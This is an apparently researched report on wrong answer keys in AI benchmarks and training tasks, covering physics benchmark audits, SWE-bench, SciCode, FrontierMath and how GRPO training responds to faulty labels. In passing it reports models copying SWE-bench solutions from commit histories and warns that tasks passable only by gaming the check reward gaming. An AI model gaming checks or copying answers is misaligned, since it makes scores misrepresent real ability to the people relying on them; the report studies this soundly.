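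*From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that twelve models all got wrong. In one, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help first, but the answer key gave checking the pulse as the first step. Another refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset, and in a third a typing error has garbled the official answer. The study calls these questions only possibly defective because no clinician has checked them.

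When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, an author should solve the question again before submitting it. Many of the Leipzig mathematicians revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies. They weren't paid for their questions, so they had less reason than a contractor to accept the models' failure without checking the key.

### Experts paid to defeat models

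News reports from 2025 and 2026 show that contractors who do this work are under growing pressure. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a linguistics expert who helped train OpenAI's o3 could write three or four tasks a week that the model couldn't do, but only one or two a week that GPT-5 couldn't do in 2025.

Errors don't become rarer at the same pace. If this expert had let through one task with a wrong key every month, that would have been about one in 14 of his successful tasks with o3 and about one in six with GPT-5. He would also be more tempted to keep a doubtful task, since it might be the only one he had that week.

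Other reports describe workers having less time to check their work. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert working for an AI lab through a talent broker says that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that workers lost their pay for tasks that ran over. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian report about people who rate the answers of Google's Gemini, working to tight deadlines and with little information. One of them was occasionally "asked to stump the model". Both reports give reasons why workers might make mistakes, but neither counts wrong answer keys.

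### Mistakes or cheating?

The easiest way to cheat a failure requirement is to write a simple question and deliberately give it a wrong answer key. Any good model will answer correctly and be marked wrong. An author paid for each accepted question could do this repeatedly if nobody checked the keys.

The evidence points mostly to honest mistakes. The star question's author supplied a written solution with correct algebra and an error only in the last line of arithmetic, which someone trying to cheat would be unlikely to do. The ampule answer plausibly came from a misleading slide. Wrong answer keys also appear where nobody had a reason to defeat a model, as in the high-school statistics exam. The Leipzig mathematicians were unpaid but still made mistakes, and Stump and colleagues removed three questions after a review by language models and later corrected four more answers.

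Some question writers use deliberate trickery that the rules allow, a well-documented practice that falls between mistake and fraud. Romero Diaz and colleagues published their list of strategies as advice to other annotators, and ELAIPBench's instructions listed misleading phrasing as a technique. Question writers who used such methods could believe that their answers were correct and that the project called for confusing questions.

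A spokeswoman for Mercor, a company that hires experts to train AI models, told Mint that some contractors had been caught breaking the rules by using AI to critique AI (*Job seekers find a new source of income*). They were cheating to save time, which is unrelated to passing off wrong answer keys as model failures.

Such fraud may still happen unnoticed, because audits record what is wrong with a question, and a deliberate error in the key looks the same as an accidental one. A buyer could look for authors whose accepted questions have wrong keys far more often than their colleagues' do, but carelessness could also produce that pattern. Confirming keys before paying for them would stop both fraud and careless errors.

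## Of the questions the strongest models still miss, how many are faulty?

GPT-5.6 Sol missed 98 of the text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam on every attempt. Physicists who reviewed these questions attributed 86 of the failures to a faulty question or answer key, 4 to grading errors and 8 to the model. Ansari and colleagues reported this in a September 2026 audit of six physics benchmarks. On two of the other five benchmarks, grading errors caused most of the apparent failures.

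### The physics audit

Three of the benchmarks, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, mostly use existing exercises and exam questions. The other three, HLE-Physics (the exam's physics subset), CMT-Benchmark (50 problems in condensed matter theory) and CritPt, contain original questions by specialists.

For HLE-Physics and the three sets of existing exercises, the auditors reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. The model got up to five attempts at each HLE-Physics and PHYBench question, and one at each question from the other two sets. The benchmarks' own graders rejected its answers to 250 of 502 questions, the same 250 that the PhD students in the previous section reviewed. The auditors counted an item as faulty if its question or key had a fault, even if the model's answer was also wrong, so the model did not necessarily get all 86 faulty questions right.

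For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, one specialist reviewed each question whether or not the model had failed it.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty items | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 missed, out of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 missed, out of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 missed, out of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 missed, out of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
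| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 out of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejected answers (4.8%) were clearly model errors. The share of missed questions that were faulty ranged from 23% on PHYBench to 88% on HLE-Physics.

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics compare formulas by fixed rules. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls, and the answer key is √6P/18. A model answered P/(3√6), which is equal, but the grader gave it zero.

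### Scores after the corrections

The auditors removed the faulty items from the first four benchmarks in the table and repaired nearly all of those in the other two. They then retested the models, using a language model as the grader. The scores below are mean@4, the average percentage correct over four attempts, except for the original CritPt scores, which come from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis and are averaged over five attempts.

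| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
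| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

The rise in scores on HLE-Physics is weak evidence that the removed questions were faulty, because deleting 86 questions that a model always fails would lift its score from 47.3% to about 82% even if all of them were sound. The evidence of faults comes almost entirely from the reviewers' judgement. On PHYBench, deleting 13 questions could raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to about 30%, so nearly all of the improvement came from replacing the grader.

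CMT-Benchmark gives a cleaner comparison, because the auditors repaired 29 questions, dropped one, and used the same grader before and after. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose 26 points after the changes. Some repairs may have made questions easier, since stating a missing assumption can also be a hint, but the auditors say they changed only what was needed to give each question a unique answer.

CritPt's result is the hardest to interpret. Its official keys are private, so the reviewers solved the challenges themselves. Against the reviewers' keys, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges with their original wording. The model's official score is 32.3%, or about 23 of 70 challenges. Even if all 23 were among the 56, the model would have solved only about 40% of those 56 according to the official keys.

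So repaired wording does not explain a gap of at least 42 points. Some official keys may be wrong, or the official grader may reject correct answers, since it reads each answer from a block of Python code and by default checks exact results to 12 significant digits. Differences in the tools available to the model may also have mattered. The reviewers could have made the same mistakes as the model, especially since they could use AI tools, though they had to verify the results themselves. Ansari and colleagues mention a separate correction by Anthropic, whose experts changed 31 of the problem statements. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on that version, which is somewhat reassuring, although Anthropic makes the model.

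### The highest score a perfect solver could get

If 86 of the 202 HLE-Physics questions are faulty, a solver that was always right and never matched a wrong key would score 116/202, or about 57%. Before the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass@4 of 55.9%, meaning it solved that share of the questions at least once in four attempts. This is only slightly below the perfect solver's score, but a reader who didn't know about the faulty questions would conclude that the model can't do nearly half of the physics.

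More generally, if a share f of the items is faulty and a correct solver matches their keys a share q of the time, the ceiling is

(1 − f) + f × q

The scores give a rough estimate of how often models match the keys of faulty questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.7% on the valid questions, which make up 57.4% of the set, so they account for about 45.2 points of its original 47.3. The other 2.1 points must come from the 86 faulty questions, so it matched their keys about 5% of the time. The same calculation gives between 5% and 12% for the other five models that Ansari and colleagues tested. These estimates are probably a little low, because the auditors found the 86 by looking where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed and would have missed any wrong key it had matched.

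The scores also let us check the claim that faulty questions make up a larger share of stronger models' failures. In this table, the first column of numbers comes from each model's original pass@4, and the second from its pass@4 on the 116 retained questions. The faulty share follows by subtraction.

| Model | Missed in all four attempts | Valid questions missed | Faulty share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
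| Qwen3.8-27B | 123 | 46 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 | 30 | 71% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98 | 25 | 74% |
| Kimi K3 | 90 | 20 | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 19 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 10 | 89% |

The shares are approximate because the two columns come from separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's share is probably too high, since the list of faulty questions came from questions that it missed. The shares are still in the order that the formula for the failure requirement predicts. All six models miss 70 to 79 of the faulty questions, while the number of valid questions they miss falls from 46 to 10.

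### Scores above the ceiling

A model that scores above the ceiling is matching the keys to some questions the auditors judged faulty. It may have seen the keys in training, learned the author's mistake from the same source, or guessed what the author meant. The auditors may also have marked too many questions as faulty.

Guessing probably explains most of the matches with faulty keys on CMT-Benchmark. Since 30 of the 50 questions were faulty, a solver that never matched a faulty question's key could score at most 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72% of the questions at least once before any were repaired, so it must have matched the keys of at least 16 faulty ones. Most of those matches are unsurprising if the typical fault was a missing assumption, because a model often assumes the same thing as the author. But when the key is a wrong number, like the −√2 for the exam question about four stars,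 a solver can match it only by repeating the author's mistake or by having seen the answer.

Memory is the better explanation for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in an existing software project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that `edit_only` was added around version 4.1 of the software, which the model could have known only from the project's later history. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark.

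OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. If models could pass only the remaining tasks, the highest possible score would be 73% by the first count or 66% by the second, but the best pass rate had already reached 80.3%.

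Part of the excess doesn't weaken the argument, because some broken tasks are too lenient. Their tests don't fully check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. Counting these tasks as passable raises the ceiling to 77% by the agents' count (30 tasks) or 75% by the engineers' (69 tasks). The best model still passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that the reviewers considered unfair to a correct solver. It may have inferred some of the unstated requirements. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes).

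### Benchmarks that nobody built to defeat a model

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from problems that software developers had already reported and fixed. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 candidates for unfair tests and kept 500. It later audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI judged 59.4% of the 138 to be materially flawed.

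In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to add support for Python's type hints to a diagram tool. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

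About 82 tasks were flawed, which is 16% of the full 500 if the other 362 had no flaws. Epoch AI, a research institute that also runs benchmarks, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of all the tasks were invalid. Since 10% of 500 is only 50 tasks, the two reviews evidently applied different standards. By either count, flaws are several times as common among the tasks that o3 often failed as in the whole set.

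SciCode, a test of scientific programming, is more useful for judging a whole benchmark because *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited all 65 test problems, not just the ones that models missed. It found 263 defects, 192 of which could cause the grader to reject a correct solution. The most common scientific defect was a convention that the author had followed but not stated. In 22 cases the grade depended on random numbers, for example drawing them in the same order as the reference program. For one target value, no method reproduces the official answer.

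SciCode's scoring magnifies the effect of these defects. Each problem consists of several steps, and a model gets credit for the problem only if it passes them all. The 192 defects affected 54% of the steps but 91% of the problems. The twelve models solved between 9% and 27% of the problems before the corrections, and between 69% and 92% after them. Their ranking also changed, with Seed 2.1 Pro falling from first place to sixth, but most of these scores come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

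If every defect made correct solutions fail, a perfect solver would have passed 46% of the steps on the original version. Kimi K3 passed 60%, so it must have passed at least 41 of the 155 defective steps. This is possible because Hu and colleagues count a step as defective when a correct solution is liable to fail, and a solver that happens to share the author's convention can still pass.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, also had many more errors than its builders first thought. Epoch AI, which runs it, first estimated that about one problem in 20 had an error, after mathematicians had reviewed every problem and then reviewed a random sample again. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out the following month and, according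 to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addresses errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed.

Some of those errors may not have affected an answer. Still, the gap between 5% and 42% suggests that the experts who did the second reviews missed most of the errors. FrontierMath is therefore also a warning about failure requirements, which depend on reviewers catching errors. Epoch AI's reviewers checked for correctness, ambiguity, difficulty and guessable answers. That list doesn't include whether models failed the question, but problem writers may still have tested their drafts on models, so FrontierMath isn't a safe example of a benchmark built without the requirement.

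### How CMT-Benchmark and CritPt were written

CMT-Benchmark (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) did use models to develop its problems. Authors wrote in a shared spreadsheet that ran their drafts through GPT-4o and three Gemini models, and they used it to make the problems harder. Once every model had failed a problem, another author reviewed it. A single failed run was apparently enough, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of those models, solved 14% of the finished problems in the published test.

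Pan and colleagues believe that this process improved their questions and helped authors remove ambiguities. This is plausible because a model's strange answer often shows how a question can be misread. But the auditors later found faults in 60% of the problems, the highest share of the six physics sets.

An author and an auditor can interpret the same failure differently, as one problem shows. It describes a row or grid of quantum spins in two magnetic fields, h and g, and asks which of four statements are true. One statement claims that the spins undergo a symmetry-breaking transition, a sudden change in how they order themselves, at some finite value of h. This is true only if g is zero, because a nonzero g leaves no symmetry to break. The key treated the statement as false, and GPT-5.6 Sol called it true. Pan and colleagues cite what appears to be this mistake as evidence that models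 misjudge the most basic symmetry of a problem. The auditor decided that the question should have specified g, added "at g = 0", and changed the key to true.

In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) write that physicists and AI researchers also studied model answers while revising the questions, but to catch formatting problems, ambiguous wording and loopholes. They avoided selecting questions because of how a particular model behaved, and they describe no rule that models must fail. Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work on average, but the auditors still found faults in 21 of the 56 they reviewed.

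### Faulty failures and faulty benchmarks

The share of faulty questions among those a model misses is easy to confuse with the share in the whole benchmark, and the audits measured both.

If a benchmark has even a few wrong keys, they will account for a high share of a good model's misses. On UGPhysics, 18 of the 22 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol missed were faulty, even though the benchmark's questions are ordinary undergraduate exercises. But the benchmark also contains the 78 questions that the model passed, so only 18% of it is known to be faulty. It can still measure models reasonably well up to a score of about 82%. If its builders had accepted only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, the benchmark would have consisted of those 22 questions, and 82% of it would have been faulty.

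HLE-Physics consists of questions selected because the weaker models of 2024 failed them, and at least 43% of them are faulty. Selecting again for the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol misses raises the faulty share to 88%.

The shares for whole benchmarks would be the natural place to look for the requirement's effect:

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Faulty share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|
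| CMT-Benchmark | Specialists, with drafts made harder against four models | 60% |
| HLE-Physics | Specialists, after leading models had failed | at least 43% |
| FrontierMath | Original problems by mathematicians | 42% |
| CritPt | Specialists, with model answers as a check on wording | 38% of those reviewed |
| SWE-bench Pro | Past changes to software projects | 27% to 34% |
| UGPhysics | Undergraduate exercises | at least 18% |
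| SWE-bench Verified | Software problems screened by engineers | at least 16% |

The two sets whose writers had to produce questions that models failed have the highest shares of faulty questions, as expected if the requirement raises the share. But this is weak evidence, because research-level questions seem to be faulty very often whoever selects them. FrontierMath and CritPt are close behind, and in SciCode, which scientists adapted from research code, more than half of the steps had a defect that could cause a correct solution to be rejected. The auditors also defined faults differently, and some saw only the questions that a model had missed. The evidence that the requirement itself raises the share is still mainly the arithmetic and Guo's experiment with photographs, where only the filter changed.

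### What the auditors could have got wrong

Reviewers who look only at failures can't find a wrong key that the model matched. In the run used for the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 104 of the HLE-Physics questions were marked correct, and nobody reviewed those questions. They make up most of the 116 counted as valid in the corrected score. If any of them are faulty, the highest score a perfect solver could get would be below 57%.

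The opposite error, calling a sound question faulty, is more worrying. The students could see the model's solution and an AI's preliminary review, and a fluent derivation could have persuaded some of them that a correct key was wrong. OpenAI had its engineers judge SWE-bench Pro tasks from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they read any AI analysis. The engineers called more tasks broken than the AI agents did, so having people judge first without AI analysis doesn't necessarily lower the number of tasks called faulty. But checking code against its tests differs from checking a physics derivation, so the result may not carry over.

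The reviewers' disagreements suggest roughly how far off the HLE-Physics count could be. Two students judged 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24, with one of them choosing "faulty" every time. If the third reviewer wrongly sided with "faulty" in all 24 cases, 62 faulty questions would remain. That is 31% of the 202, which would put the ceiling at 69%. Yeadon and colleagues found a similar share, 28%, in their own sample of the exam's physics questions.

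In 11 of the 24 disputes, however, one student blamed a grader error and neither thought the model was wrong. Only the other 13 could prove to be model errors, which would bring the total to at most 21 of the 98. Unless students often agreed on the same wrong verdict, most of the model's apparent failures on this set were not clear evidence of a mistake in physics.

### The mistakes that remained

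After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts at each of 45 questions across the six benchmarks, 19 of them in HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues looked for patterns in these and found that the model sometimes ignored a case the question allows. For instance, it agreed that a certain material is superconducting, although the question permits a setting in which the electrons can't move between sites.

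The model also used correct results where they don't apply. In a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, it combined the fragments' landing positions on every attempt as if they had landed at the same moment. Another question, about vacuum diagrams in quantum field theory, asked for the sum of three numbers. On all four attempts, the model correctly found the numbers (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals instead.

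## What does a model learn when it is trained on wrong answer keys?

A wrong answer key misleads a model in training only if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer. If it never does, the model learns nothing from the item, and the computing time is wasted. Requiring that models fail a task removes many of the wrong keys that the model would have matched, so those that remain are probably less harmful than the ones in the most alarming experiments. Tasks that a model can pass only by gaming the check are a more serious worry, because training on them rewards gaming.

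### The training update

Much reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO calculates a weight for each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely.

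In the earlier question, a $1,000 machine loses 10% of its value every year. After two years it is worth $810, but the author's key is $800. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, of which 15 give $810 and one repeats the author's mistake. The average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or about 0.242. The wrong attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about +3.87. Each correct attempt gets (0 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about −0.26. The update pushes the model towards the mistake and away from the correct method.

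If all 16 attempts give $810, every weight is 0 and the computing time is wasted.

If a share p of the attempts match the answer key, each matching attempt gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and every other attempt gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

| Attempts that match the key, out of 16 | Weight of each match | Weight of each other attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
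| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

If the model usually makes the same mistake as the author, as in the last row, the single correct attempt takes the heaviest penalty.

When only one of 16 attempts matches the answer key, that attempt gets a large weight, but the item as a whole has less influence than one the model matches half the time. The positive weights add up to 3.87 with one match and to 8 with eight. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checks, mentions a variant called Dr. GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In that variant, a single match would get +0.94 and each other attempt −0.06.

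All these weights would be the same if the key were right and the question merely hard, so a developer can't distinguish the two cases from the rewards alone. A single correct attempt in 16 would also get +3.87, which is what the developer wants from a hard item.

### Which wrong keys do harm

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it cannot. In practice this is a matter of degree. The previous section estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol matched the keys of the faulty exam questions in Ansari and colleagues' physics audit about 5% of the time. If every attempt at a question had a 5% chance of matching its wrong key, 56% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one match. The matches probably cluster on a few questions, though, so most wrong keys would have no effect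 and a few would do harm repeatedly.

Some training algorithms, such as DAPO, the best known, discard a group of attempts at an item if they all earned the same reward. This removes the items that the model always passes and the wrong keys that no attempt matched. Fewer wrong keys remain, but the model sometimes matches each of them, so each one pushes it towards an error.

A failure requirement has nearly the opposite effect, because it rejects an item when the model matches the key. Suppose the rule requires eight failures in eight attempts. A wrong key that the model matches half the time has a 1 in 256 chance of passing, while one that it matches 5% of the time has a 66% chance. The wrong keys that remain are mostly inactive because the model rarely matches them, at least for the model used for screening. For a buyer who follows this rule strictly, the main harm from wrong keys is wasted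 computing time.

This protection is weaker if the developer trains a different model, which may make other mistakes. It disappears if the rule has a minimum pass rate, such as one success in eight attempts. That minimum excludes every wrong key the model didn't match in those attempts, but the model has matched each remaining wrong key at least once, so training can reward the wrong answer. Ambiguous questions that pass are less of a problem, because rewarding the author's reading mostly teaches the model to guess what authors mean.

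### Improvement from random rewards

In 2025 some researchers began to doubt that correct answer keys mattered much. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with the true answers. The first version of the paper also reported a gain of 24.1 points from labels that were supposed to be wrong.

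A random reward contains no information about the answer, so the model must have had the ability already. GRPO limits how far a single update can change the probability of an attempt, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit, called clipping, favours whatever the model already tended to do. Before training, this model reasoned by writing computer code, without running it, in 65% of its answers, and afterwards it did so in over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two model families from other developers.

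*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* then repeated the training on newly generated calculations that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random or wrong rewards produced either little change or small, unstable gains.

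Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baselines behind this and similar claims. They argue that a model trained to reason better should at least outscore the original model when that model is given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no further training.

Memorised tests can't fully explain the gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 on "problems" made of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. When an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the random tokens, accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. There was no right answer to learn or remember, so training must have made an existing ability easier to use. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) re-examined the clipping explanation and concluded that clipping has too small an effect to provide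 a learning signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

If a model improves after training on a doubtful set of tasks, that alone gives the buyer no evidence that the answer keys were correct, because rewards assigned at random can also improve a model.

### Training on labels that really are wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the supposedly wrong labels from *Spurious Rewards*, which were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a program had marked wrong. In a first sample of 20, eight were right. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, an automatic equivalence test and some manual review, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the set as correct. In most cases the official key listed only one of several valid answers, and in the rest the program had failed to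 recognise an equivalent form. These errors occurred in an ordinary training set, where no author was trying to defeat a model.

Using groups of 16 attempts, they then trained the same model on the 12,769 problems with labels that really were wrong. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded simply for putting an answer in a box.

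The harm grew with the share of wrong labels, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, and Zhu and Kang found no level at which it disappeared. The models trained on wrong labels also wrote shorter answers, and they solved fewer problems than the untrained model when given several attempts at each. During training, the average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, because the wrong labels were the model's own mistakes and it could match them easily. A developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

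Zhu and Kang tried five improved algorithms, including DAPO, on data with 50% wrong labels. None consistently beat plain GRPO on the same data, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct labels. This fits the arithmetic above, since discarding uniform groups can't remove a wrong key that the model often matches.

Their last experiment used 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset in which a model turns a question into a database query. They found that 372 of the tasks (62%) needed correcting. Five models trained on the original tasks scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This is the best evidence here for ordinary buyers of tasks, because the errors were real mistakes by human authors. However, the error rate was extreme, and each training set had only 600 tasks.

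### Inactive and active keys compared

Yang and colleagues tested their distinction between inactive and active labels by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, with some of the labels replaced. For inactive labels, they used text that the model was very unlikely to produce. For active labels, they used wrong answers that the model had just given. The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests, on which the model scored 24.8 before training.

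| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% inactive labels, only 80 problems had a correct answer, and the model still improved by more than 11 points. With 90% active labels, it ended up worse than it began. Active labels at 10% did about as much damage as inactive labels at 30%. The differences in the middle rows are small, and the inactive scores hardly change between 50% and 90%, so chance variation between runs may account for some of the pattern. The gap between active and inactive labels was clearer on three tests outside mathematics. At 50%, for example, the model scored 57.2 after training with inactive labels and 49.1 with active ones.

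The active labels were a worst case because they changed with the model, so it could always match them. A real wrong key stays the same, and the model may stop matching it as it learns from the other items. Yang and colleagues saw something like this early in training, when the model's most common answers to the mislabelled problems also became more accurate. Their correction method uses this effect by replacing a label with the model's most common answer once that answer has been stable and becoming more frequent. With 50% active labels, the method raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9.

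Other experiments fit the same distinction, though the models differ widely. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) altered correct answers by small random amounts. Training still worked well with 60% of the labels wrong. With 90% wrong, the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example, even though about 120 of its labels were still correct.

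*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the model's own most frequent wrong answer as the label, so every wrong label was active. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% of labels wrong. Llama models got worse results when 50% or more of the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems. Llama learned the wrong mathematics labels almost as fast as the right ones.

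*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used the model's majority answer as the key. Performance improved at first and then collapsed, as the model reinforced its own errors and its majority answers grew less accurate. Leaving out the wrong majority answers kept training stable.

Zhu and Kang also labelled every problem with a random whole number. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, even though these labels should have been mostly harmless, since a model will rarely match a random number. One possible reason is that, with no correct labels, the only updates came from chance matches, each with a large weight. Wrong keys that a model rarely matches may therefore be harmless only when enough of the other keys are right.

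### Random errors and errors on hard items

Many studies that call this kind of training robust tested a different problem, in which the grader makes random mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes such a grader by the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of correct answers it rejects. Subtracting both from 1 gives J. According to Gupta and Joshi, the theory predicts slower learning when J is above zero, no learning at zero, and collapse below zero, and results on programming tasks match these predictions.

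Experiments with random errors often show modest losses in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. A Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed. Zhu and Kang's model lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 when half of its labels were wrong. Researchers therefore sometimes describe losses of similar size differently, some as evidence that training is robust and others as evidence that noise is destructive.

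*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) used a verifier that accepted 10% of incorrect answers and rejected 20% of correct ones, again at random. Two corrections based on the known error rates brought the results close to those with clean rewards. When Zhu and Kang applied one of these corrections to labels made from the model's own errors, it didn't help, even though they gave it the true error rates. Such corrections assume that an error is equally likely on any question.

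A failure requirement breaks that assumption, because wrong keys make up a larger share of the items that models fail. In the example with 95 valid items and 50 wrong keys, suppose the model now solves 20% of the valid items and 90% of the wrongly keyed ones. It gives 19 correct answers on the valid items and 45 on the wrongly keyed ones, so the grader rejects 70% of its correct answers. If the grader accepts no wrong answers, J is 0.3. At that level, the programming experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite produced scores of 16.0 or less, compared with 20.8 for a clean grader.

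But J is an average over the whole set, and GRPO compares attempts only within a single question. If the grader rejects every attempt at the 50 wrongly keyed questions, those questions produce no update, and the model can still learn from the other 95. So results for random errors don't necessarily apply to a set selected by requiring models to fail. They could overstate the harm if the wrong keys produce no updates, or understate it if the model's answers match many of them.

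Researchers have barely tested training on errors that are concentrated in hard items. Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes covers 16 studies. These include random errors, wrong labels taken from the model's own answers, and checks that a model can exploit, but none has errors that become more common as items get harder. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study that measured one kind of checker that judges answers without a key. The checker rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter, but nobody in that study trained a model with it.

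*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) comes closer. It compares labels flipped at random with labels flipped more often on difficult examples, keeping the average error rate equal, and measures the effect of letting a learner choose the examples it is least sure about. The paper doesn't study reinforcement learning, and none of its examples has more than a 45% chance of a wrong label. The share of wrong keys can pass 80% when tasks are kept only if a nearly perfect model fails them.

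*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to study rules that drop training items because of their measured difficulty. One version removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and another removed 27.6%, but the trained models differed by less than one point. The experiment was too small to prove that the models performed equally well, and it studied unreliable difficulty measurements rather than wrong keys.

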